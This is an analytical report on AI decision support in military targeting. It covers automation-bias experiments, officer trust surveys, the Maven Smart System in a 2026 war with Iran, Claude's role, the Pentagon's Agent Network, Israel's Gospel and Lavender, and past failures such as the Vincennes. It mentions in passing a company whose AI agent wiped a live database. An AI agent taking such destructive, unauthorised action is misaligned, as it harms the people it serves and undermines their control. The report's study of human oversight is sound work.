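In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It tests for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice by eye. The estimated chance of switching to wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public group.

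The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, and cared little whether it was an AI or a human. Neither factor had a significant effect on the young public. The cadets' response is encouraging, because test results are a better reason to trust an adviser than whether it is human.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice at similar rates, 44% for cadets and 45% for the public. These percentages are probably misleading, because the "rejections" seem to include many cadets who were right from the start and had nothing to change. The study had 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and four of the nine conditions gave AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it. The analysis uses 516. Random advice would contradict the first answer only about half the time, so an analysis limited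 to contradictions would have had about 260 rounds.

If the advice was right in half of the 516 rounds, cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those 258 rounds and changed it in 29. Cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, so about 59 of the 258 first answers were probably wrong, and the advice corrected roughly half of them. If cadets found the real rounds harder than practice, they may have taken good advice even less often.

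### How accurate the team is

These figures can be used to estimate how well a cadet and a machine do together:

team accuracy = (machine's accuracy × share of final answers right after right advice) + (machine's error rate × share right after wrong advice)

A cadet who is right 77% of the time alone is right 88% of the time with correct advice, a gain of about 11 points (29 corrections out of 258). Wrong advice lowers the cadet's accuracy to 69%, a loss of about 8 points. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the cadet and machine together are right 86% of the time (0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.69), which is better than the cadet alone but worse than the machine alone.

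The table varies the machine's accuracy and how often wrong advice misleads the person, and holds everything else at the cadets' level.

| Machine's accuracy | Never misled | Misled at the cadets' rate (8.3%) | Misled at the public's rate (18.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 80% | 76% |
| 75% | 85% | 83% | 81% |
| 90% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

Automation bias lowers accuracy most when the machine is often wrong. If the machine is 60% accurate, a person misled at the public's rate does slightly worse with it than without it. If it is 90% accurate, even eliminating the bias adds only about one percentage point, because the machine is seldom wrong. Rejecting good advice lowers accuracy far more at that level. The team's accuracy would rise by about five points if cadets accepted three quarters of the corrections they needed instead of half.

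Average accuracy is a poor measure for targeting because it counts missing a military depot and bombing a civilian dairy as equal errors. A headquarters might reasonably accept accuracy several points lower to avoid a few strikes on civilians.

The calculation also makes the doubtful assumption that people behave the same way whatever the machine's accuracy. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. The advice in the aircraft task was wrong half the time, so officers who had seen a targeting system get fifty nominations right in a row would probably check the next one less carefully than the cadets checked the advice they received.

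### Soldiers deciding whether to shoot

People may treat advice differently when deciding whether to kill someone than when identifying an aircraft on a screen, which has no consequences. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each cadet watched 12 video clips while playing the gunner of a remote weapon covering a patrol. A stranger appeared, carrying a weapon in some clips and a phone or camera in others, and the cadet could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had correct labels like those of object-recognition software, some had incorrect ones, and some had none.

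The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the cadets chose correctly. What the stranger was holding mattered much more in several comparisons. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on what they could see, and point out that the instructions had warned them the labels could be wrong. With only 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. In one comparison, the estimated benefit of correct labels was 0.44 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.39, so the true effect could be anything from a small harm to a considerable benefit.

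The cadets could see the rifle, but an officer reviewing a target list usually has only a summary. An Israeli study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), comes closer to the officer's situation. Its researchers built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of the researchers, Shereshevsky, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was particularly clear where many civilians might be harmed, but more detailed information eliminated it.

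Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and objects that legal scholars often assume it without data. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. Comparing responses to human and machine advice also does not show how often participants accept bad advice. If they trusted human officers too much and the machine slightly less, they would look averse to the machine while still approving bad strikes recommended by both. To rule that out, the researchers would need to know which recommendations were wrong and how often participants rejected them.

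Reluctance to approve individual machine-generated targets may not reduce the total number of strikes. Shereshevsky gives a hypothetical example in which a human process finds 100 lawful targets a year and a system generates 50 a day. If officers approved 90% of the human staff's targets and only 10% of the system's, they would approve 90 strikes a year from the human staff and about 1,825 from the system.

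### What officers say they trust

Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, has asked senior officers about their trust in AI. Lushenko (2023), *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, argues that officers can approve technologies they do not trust. If so, a survey of trust is a poor predictor of how an officer will respond to a nomination on screen.

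Lushenko's most detailed study, *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), uses an October 2023 survey of officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged between 36 and 55. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army uses in a large war against a peer adversary. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions: platform, purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian casualties, soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other country had adopted the technology. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to 0–1. Because the features varied independently, he could estimate each one's average effect on trust.

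| Change in the description | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian casualties instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of partial human control | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Neither the platform nor whether a rival such as China had adopted the technology made a meaningful difference. In written comments, one officer distrusted any system that could kill a thousand or more civilians to save two soldiers, but would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American troops. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

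These officers were more selective about trusting machines than soldiers are often assumed to be. Even so, their average trust in fully autonomous technology was 0.59, above the middle of the scale. It fell to 0.47, below the middle, for the technology with the most civilian casualties.

Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic-level decisions, such as whether to use force abroad. But the officers rated a technology used in a war already under way, not one that advises whether to start a war. He argues that senior officers probably apply similar criteria at every level of war, which is plausible, but this survey did not test it. The officers also learned, before rating the technology, how many people it had killed, whereas an officer approving a strike has only an estimate, perhaps from the same system.

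### Training, explanations and a second look

Official texts mostly rely on training to prevent automation bias. For example, a 2023 political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, asks states to train personnel to understand what their systems can and cannot do, partly to reduce this bias.

The West Point results are encouraging for training, but they do not show that it works, because nobody was randomly assigned to be a cadet. The cadets did better on the practice task, all attended an American academy, earned a small course credit for taking part and took the survey three years after the public, when AI was much more familiar. The gap between the cadets and the public remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, background in AI and several other differences. But background in AI did not itself predict who followed wrong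 advice, so the cadets' AI courses may not be the reason. Military habits or greater effort could explain the gap equally well.

If a little knowledge makes people rely on AI more, as the nine-country results suggest it may, a two-hour introductory course might leave officers more trusting of it than before. An academy could test this by randomly choosing half of a class to take its AI course first, then giving everyone the aircraft task.

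The evidence for providing explanations is more direct. Extra detail closed the gap in the Israeli experiments and, according to the abstract, encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Closing that gap is an improvement only if the recommendations deserve more trust, and convincing details may make a false nomination more dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti in which the most effective designs made people verify the output independently, and note that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Links to the original picture and the intercepts would therefore probably help the officer with the depot more than a paragraph explaining the software's confidence.

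That problem is more serious with language models, which can write a fluent justification for almost anything. Perry, in *Trust But Verify*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, compares language models for military use on published tests of qualities such as truthfulness and robustness. He finds none perfect, though some suit military work better than others. These scores may help a force choose a model, but neither they nor the aircraft, video and targeting experiments show whether a staff officer would notice when a language model was wrong.

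The third remedy is to require a person to review the output before anything happens. In the aircraft experiments, participants did this in every round with advice, but they committed to an answer before they saw the recommendation. Someone who has just written "friendly" has to notice when the advice disagrees. Most targeting software would show the recommendation first, so the reviewer might never form a separate opinion. Bias could easily be higher in that case, so the published rates may understate the bias in a headquarters. Researchers could measure the difference by showing half the participants the advice before they answer.

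A force could follow the order used in the experiments by having an analyst judge a sample of sites before seeing the machine's labels. This would take time, and analysts could not do it for thousands of nominations a day, but a sample would also show how often they disagree with the software.

### One adviser and one person

All these experiments gave one person advice that appeared to come from one source. Reassuring results may not carry over from one kind of military AI to another, just as the criticisms that Wood and colleagues discuss may not. Cadets who ignored a wrong label on a rifle they could see might still accept the depot chain's confidence score. The rounds in which participants could not check the advice by eye would be the closest to that situation, but Kahn and colleagues excluded them from their measure of automation bias because it would be unfair to blame participants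 for following advice they could not check.

Kahn and colleagues also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could revise their answers only after receiving advice. Such errors may be the more common kind when a commander sees only three options out of hundreds. To study them, researchers could give officers a ranked list with the best option removed, include a button that reveals the remaining options, and count how many officers press it.

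In a team, an analyst may pass a doubtful nomination because a lawyer will see it later, while the lawyer assumes that the analyst has checked the picture. Kahn and colleagues raise the related possibility that a headquarters' procedures instruct people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The individuals would then have no bias for an experiment like theirs to detect, and the fault would lie with whoever wrote the procedure. The researchers suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

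It is also unknown whether people discount a flag that merely repeats an earlier one. Researchers could show officers pairs of flags, some from independent components and some from components that share a model, tell half of the officers which components share a model, and compare how often each group approves. If the officers who knew about the shared model still approved repeated flags as often as independent ones, disclosing the shared model would not be enough, and the software would have to combine the repeated flags into one before officers saw them.

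## Observation of systems in use

In a working headquarters, one platform may flag a site, rank the options for attacking it, pass on the order and record the result. The best-documented platform of this kind is the US military's Maven Smart System. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said in September 2026 that it had over 100,000 users, about twice as many as in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

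### From drone video to a targeting platform

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the wider Maven program, which still produces image-recognition models, from the Maven Smart System, the platform on which people see and use the results. ("Maven" means the platform from here on.)

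An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before such software people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Both men had reasons to stress the problem, but there is little doubt that it was severe.

In the Pentagon's demonstrations, computer-vision models search live video and draw a yellow box around each potential target. Analysts can confirm or correct the label. An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other means of attack, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches the outcome on the same screen. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used 179 data sources for its version of Maven in 2024. In the depot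 example, Maven would handle detection, fusion, matching weapons to the target and ranking options, almost the whole chain.

Public evidence on how well the detection works is limited and rather unfavorable. Tech Brew reports that in US military tests, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with about 84% for human analysts. The estimates based on the aircraft experiments suggest that a person gains little from a machine that is right 60% of the time, and may even do worse with it. But participants in those experiments looked at every aircraft themselves, whereas Maven also searches images that no analyst would open, where a mediocre search is better than none. Developers have changed the models since 2024, and no newer accuracy figure appears to be public.

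The armed forces have extended Maven well beyond its first users. A May 2024 contract provided for thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By March 2026 every combatant command used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. In October 2026 the US Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including the reserves. The Marines have also replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Commanders who use Maven therefore get information about both their own forces and the enemy's from the same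 software.

### Twenty people and two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) is a CSET study of how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad, used and refined Maven. Researchers interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one development exercise. The corps had refined Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practised finding, choosing and attacking targets. The exercises began with simple simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. In the study's most quoted finding about Maven, the corps is said to have matched, with roughly 20 people, the performance of the targeting cell for urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff.

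The researchers saw operators and developers working together, but they do not report timing the two cells or counting their errors. Probasco does not define "performance", because her study is about how the Army developed the software and she considered details of its use unsuitable for publication. The 2003 cell also worked in a real war, while the corps demonstrated its efficiency in exercises.

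*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) states the claim slightly more strongly than the earlier study did. It says that 20 people did work that had "required" 2,000, while the earlier study said only that the older cell "benefitted" from that many. Nobody tested whether the 2003 cell could have managed with fewer, and some of its staff may have done work that Maven does not replace. A large saving in staff is still plausible, since much of the old work was copying data between systems, but a hundredfold saving has not been established.

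Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour. If 20 people divided these decisions equally, with one person settling each, they would have 72 seconds per decision. The goal includes decisions to dismiss a target. Published accounts do not report how often people reject what the software shows them, but a headquarters could find out by counting its dismissals.

Encouragingly, soldiers in the exercises noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and the developers improved it. But these soldiers knew the software unusually well and had its developers close at hand, on a 90-day cycle of development and testing. Most of Maven's 100,000 users probably have neither advantage.

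CSET's case studies for joint forces are projections about systems that do not exist yet. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine how software could support the resupply of ammunition to Army artillery and missile units, and the 72-hour cycle in which planners assign aircraft to targets. They estimate that scheduling the aircraft could take a few hours instead of 12 to 18, using methods like those of parcel companies. They doubt that software can reliably do weaponeering, although the Air Force's DASH 2 tools attempted much the same job.

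Their description of current practice does include a good argument for a shared platform. Planners keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides, and different headquarters hold different copies. If one headquarters moves a site to the no-strike list, another may still have it on an old target list. A single live database would prevent that mistake, but any uncorrected error in it would reach every headquarters.

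### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 in the first 96. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House put the total at more than 13,000 after 38 days. Officials say Maven helped make this pace possible.

The totals can be converted into daily rates.

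| Period | Targets struck (approximate) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Next 72 hours | 1,000 | 333 |
| Following 34 days | 11,000 | 324 |

The rate fell by two thirds after the first day and then stayed roughly level. A likely reason for the drop is that staffs had prepared many of the first day's targets beforehand. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a planning process in which intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, as well as no-strike lists, before planners turn it into a war plan. The first day is therefore poor evidence of how fast Maven finds new targets. The later rate is better evidence, though the supply of aircraft and munitions may have limited it more than the software did.

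The comparisons with earlier wars are inconsistent. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Manson (2026) reports in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the effort as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If Cooper was counting targets, US forces managed about half as many in 2003 without Maven, not a tenth. He may have meant something broader, in which case his figure cannot support a claim about targeting speed.

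Maven's contribution to each strike is also unclear. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesperson, told Manson that AI did the initial screening of data and produced "points of interest", which analysts then verified. Klare describes a larger role, in which commanders can have the system generate target lists by criteria such as radar station or missile battery and rank them by strategic importance. He says that after an attack, it can review the damage reports and produce new lists within minutes.

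Much of this work now happens on Maven, so a strike can involve Maven even if a person found the target by traditional means. Nobody has published how many of the 13,000 targets the software suggested first, or how many of its suggestions officers rejected. Those two numbers would show much better than the total whether people or the software were choosing targets.

The number of strikes also does not show whether they helped achieve the war's aims. Defense One quotes Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who saw "operational excellence" in the campaign but no causal mechanism linking the targets to those aims. Doctrine makes the commander responsible for establishing that link in the first phase of the targeting cycle, and a faster targeting process cannot establish it later.

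### Claude's role and the dispute with the Pentagon

Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring Anthropic's language model Claude to classified networks, and Claude later powered Maven's language functions. Accounts of its role in Iran differ. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. An extract on the link blog skybrian attributes this account to two unnamed people and credits the work to Maven "powered by Claude", without separating what the model did from what the platform did.

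Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that helps coordinate the other models and gives users a simpler way to work with them, but makes no targeting recommendations itself. Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any language model. Manson's unnamed sources, by contrast, called Claude central to the operations against Iran.

Even the modest version would give Claude some influence over decisions. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, has said that language models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. A summary of thousands of detections has to leave most of them out, and an officer is unlikely to ask about a site the summary omitted.

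Anthropic wanted to keep contractual bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Pentagon demanded the "any lawful use" terms that Hegseth's strategy required. After the talks failed, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results by the time CSIS wrote. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to supply models for classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department would never again depend on a single model.

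The dispute mattered less for decision support than the publicity suggests. Manson reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported work on lethal operations within the company's two limits. Neither side's reported position therefore ruled out using a language model to help rank targets for a commander to approve. However, a new supplier's model would make different mistakes from Claude's, so officers who had learned when to distrust Claude would have to learn when to distrust the new model.

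### The Agent Network

On 25 June 2026, the Pentagon announced the Agent Network, one of the projects in Hegseth's January strategy. The press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds". The network builds on Palantir's work for Maven and on software from Lumbra, a company that makes tools for coordinating agents. The regional commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners.

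The release states that the network does not autonomously select or strike targets and leaves commanders in charge of every decision. MeriTalk reports that the network's "human-supervised" agents will support "predictive targeting" among other work. The department does not explain that phrase. If it means estimating where targets will appear, it is the kind of forecasting CSET trusts least.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports several concerns from critics. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues that a language model performs only a limited number of operations for each piece of text it processes, and that it will invent an answer if a task needs more computation. The mathematics is sound for a model working alone, but an agent can pass a difficult calculation to an ordinary program, such as one for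 weaponeering. Sikka's argument is therefore a reason to check which jobs the language model does itself, but it does not establish that the whole network must fail.

Illia Pashkov, who runs SINT Labs, is more impressed by agents but worries about their confidence. He mentions a company whose agent wiped a live database. An agent that can only read data and write options could not do that, but it could still misread the data and list its options confidently. Pashkov wants agents to have limits, a logbook and a human who "owns the call".

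Many offices are beginning to use agents, and some let staff build their own. A Defense Department intelligence security official who does not work directly on the Agent Network said that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge, and Defense One reports that governing them all will be nearly impossible. A headquarters can hardly measure how a chain of agents performs if staff keep adding to it.

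### Gospel and Lavender

The most serious allegations concern Israel's systems in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures for attack, while Lavender reportedly marks individuals as suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. A separate tool alerted staff when a marked person entered their family home.

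The officers also said that the army had approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked several hundred of its results by hand and found about 90% of them correct. This is the source of the widely repeated 10% error rate, which Responsible Statecraft states as fact and incorrectly calls a "false positive rate". The reported check measured the share of marked people who were marked wrongly, which would be about 3,700 of the 37,000. A false positive rate is the share of innocent people who are marked wrongly, so a rate of 10% in a population of two million civilians would mean 200,000 people. Even 3,700 is a very large number of people to put at risk of attack, particularly if nobody examined their cases for longer than 20 seconds.

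The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. The two accounts could refer to the same software, since a database that combines several sources can also produce a list of people, but they differ on what the analysts did with it. An analyst who spent 20 seconds on a target did not examine it independently, unless they had already studied the case.

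Outsiders have confirmed few of the claims they repeat about these systems. The army has publicly described the Gospel, so its existence is not in dispute. A former chief of staff said that one system could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously, according to Tech Brew. But the two figures may not be comparable, because analysts may once have spent months on a single bunker, while the newer count may include objects that earlier staffs would have considered too minor to list. The approval times, the 90% sample and the 37,000 names still rest on the accounts of unnamed officers, and no independent investigator appears to have published the records that could confirm or refute them.

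Participants in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments were wary of machine advice, but this does not contradict the officers' account. The participants had no commander demanding more targets, whereas the officers described an army under intense pressure in the months after the Hamas attack of October 2023.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group Ukraine's Delta with these systems because it also gathers intelligence from many sources to support military decisions, but they warn that the systems differ substantially. A shared map can help a Ukrainian officer without ranking anything, so Delta's inclusion in the group does not make it an interdependent AI system.

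### Applying the five tests

The published accounts allow a provisional answer to most of the five questions that separate a tool from part of the decision.

| Question | Maven | Agent Network | Gospel and Lavender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person reach the evidence without the system? | Less than before | Not disclosed | Disputed |
| Does one component's output feed another? | Yes | Yes, by design | Reportedly, for Lavender |
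| Does the system settle which options appear, and when? | Largely | Yes, as announced | Largely, by the officers' account |
| Does action follow unless someone objects? | No, as far as is known | No, according to the Pentagon | No; officers approved each attack |
| Do results flow back into the data? | Reportedly | Not disclosed | Not known |

Maven and the Agent Network therefore appear to be interdependent AI systems, and Lavender does too if the officers' account is right. The Gospel's internal workings are less clear.

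An analyst using Maven can usually open the picture behind a label, probably faster than before. But ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports that Maven has replaced, in the words of the Pentagon's AI chief, "six, eight, ten" older systems. Those systems were slow and awkward, and some analysts had to compare printouts from different terminals, but when one system was wrong, an analyst could check another.

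Nearly all official reassurances concern the question about defaults. Cooper promised in March that "humans will always make final decisions", according to DefenseScoop. Hawkins said that the tools do not make targeting decisions, and the Agent Network release says much the same. These statements may be accurate, but they address only the question on which all the systems look like decision support, and leave out how the options reached the human. After approval, Maven can automatically send targets and fire orders to artillery units, so a person who changes their mind may have little time to stop the attack.

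The evidence on feedback is mostly Klare's account of damage reports leading to new target lists. These reports could be useful if they come from an independent source. If the same models interpret the pictures before and after the strike, Maven could repeat the mistake with the dairy. The Brennan Center says the Pentagon is also reportedly using AI in Iran to evaluate whether targeting is legal. A lawyer who received that evaluation would need to know whether it relied on the same data as the nomination, since an outdated record would introduce the same error into both.

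### What outsiders can check

In February 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general listed its evaluation of Maven's integration by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran much of the program (DoD OIG, 2026). The report is classified, and no redacted version is available. The Department of War OIG's public summary, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, lists one open recommendation, which is also classified. The evaluation evidently found something to correct, but outsiders cannot tell whether it concerned errors, security or paperwork.

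Independent testing may also become scarcer. In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered the office that oversees operational tests of weapon systems to cut its workforce and drop duties not required by statute, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor. The effect on Maven is uncertain because it is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. But the Pentagon promises "rigorous testing" for the Agent Network, and an independent office would be the obvious choice to confirm that the testing took place.

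Most of the remaining evidence comes from people with an interest in the answer. CSIS drew partly on unpublished Palantir documents, and its statement that Maven speeds up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" is not based on any measurement of judgement. Soldiers who use the tools have also claimed large improvements. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* says the tools cut the life cycle of a target "from days to minutes". That may be true of the targets it refers to, but it doesn't show how many were wrong. Critics have interests too, and unnamed sources on either side may have grievances or have seen only part of a system.

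None of the public accounts includes a proper comparison group. The Marine Corps could have created one with little extra effort. It gave dozens of units access to Maven in August 2025 and extended access to everyone in October 2026, so for more than a year it had similar units with and without the software. If it had given both groups the same recorded intelligence and counted their false nominations, missed targets and hours of work, it could have separated Maven's effect from that of better sensors or more experienced staff. It could still run this test with units that have only just begun using Maven.

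### Practice and doctrine

Hawkins told Manson that Central Command uses AI in a rigorous process "aligned with US policy, military doctrine and the law". The process Defense One outlines resembles the doctrinal targeting cycle, and a lawyer still advises the commander. Maven speeds up the work within these steps without formally removing any of them.

The time people have for each step may have changed considerably. If lawyers spent ten minutes on each of the roughly 330 targets struck on a typical day, the reviews would take 55 hours, or about seven lawyers working eight-hour shifts. Central Command could probably assign that many, but it has not disclosed how many lawyers it used or how long they spent, so readers cannot tell whether the legal step was a real check or a formality. The strike on a school in Minab has made that question more urgent.

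In other respects, doctrine has followed practice. Maven was central to the XVIII Airborne Corps' targeting by 2022, and every combatant command had licences by early 2026, but the revised joint targeting doctrine, which includes a chapter on AI, came out only in April 2026. Stanley told Harper's publication that operational staff take the Pentagon's algorithms and "reconstruct" their own process around them, much as Hegseth's strategy requires. Units may therefore have changed a procedure by the time doctrine writers describe it.

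US officials also describe the same software differently depending on their purpose. Hawkins, speaking for Central Command, told journalists that its AI systems were tools. Four days later, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote a memo to make Maven a permanent program, with the aim of establishing "AI-enabled decisionmaking" as the cornerstone of the Pentagon's command and control strategy. Hawkins was answering a question about who authorises strikes and Feinberg was arguing for funding, so neither was necessarily misleading anyone. But Maven passes most of the tests for an interdependent system, so Feinberg's description fits it better.

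*US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (New Kerala, 2026) reports Cooper's statement in April that "humans are always in the loop". The revised doctrine also uses the phrase to describe current practice, and treats systems in which AI initiates actions as a future development. About two months after approving the doctrine, the Pentagon announced agents that continuously scan intelligence and give commanders options they did not request. An agent that does this has already initiated something, although a person still decides whether to strike.

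## Reports of failures and near misses

Outsiders seldom learn what an officer saw on the screen before approving a strike, unless the strike goes badly wrong and somebody investigates. Investigators can then establish where the error arose, who could have caught it and what the force changed afterwards. Two of the most useful inquiries concern air-defence systems that predate modern AI. Their software followed rules engineers had written, but it already sorted and labelled aircraft for crews who had only minutes to decide.

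### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner had just left Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, found that the ship's Aegis system had worked as designed. It recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. But an operator reported a military code associated with F-14s, probably because he had left his equipment set to the range of the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending, although their own consoles showed it climbing. Fogarty attributed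 this to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort new information to fit what they expect. One officer warned that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat.

Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. The false information came from a chain of people passing reports to one another, so the case is a poor example of excessive trust in a machine.

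The design did make their mistake harder to notice. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so someone had to read it from a small display and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended improving the displays. Fogarty also called for research on stress in crews operating such systems, and the Navy later funded a programme on decision-making under stress.

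### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. Less than two weeks later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew believed the system's incorrect classification of the aircraft. A British board of inquiry found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because of how it was flying. The criteria were broad because they covered such missiles from around the world rather than the specific threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, so it did not answer the battery's electronic challenge. The battery also lacked the communications to get a wider picture of aircraft in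 the area. Its crew had about a minute to decide and thought they were defending themselves. They had trained to recognise generic threats but not to spot false alarms.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust it. Automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, but during the main fighting Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mislabelled one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false alarms. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to match.

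Feldman and colleagues also list trust in the system as a contributing factor in the Patriot losses. They argue that continuous users of a system come to hand over responsibility to it without noticing, and that designers should generally assume they hand over all of it. That seems reasonable for a battery with a minute to decide, but it does not fit the Vincennes, where greater reliance on the machine might have saved the airliner. A general instruction to trust automation less would have addressed only the Patriot losses.

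### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian officials gave higher totals, and the US government had not confirmed any figure when the investigation opened.

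The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. A US analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not feed the main military intelligence database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and staff loaded the site into Maven with the other potential targets.

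Within days of the strike, US investigators thought US forces were probably responsible, Stewart and Ali reported for Reuters in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Hegseth then announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026).

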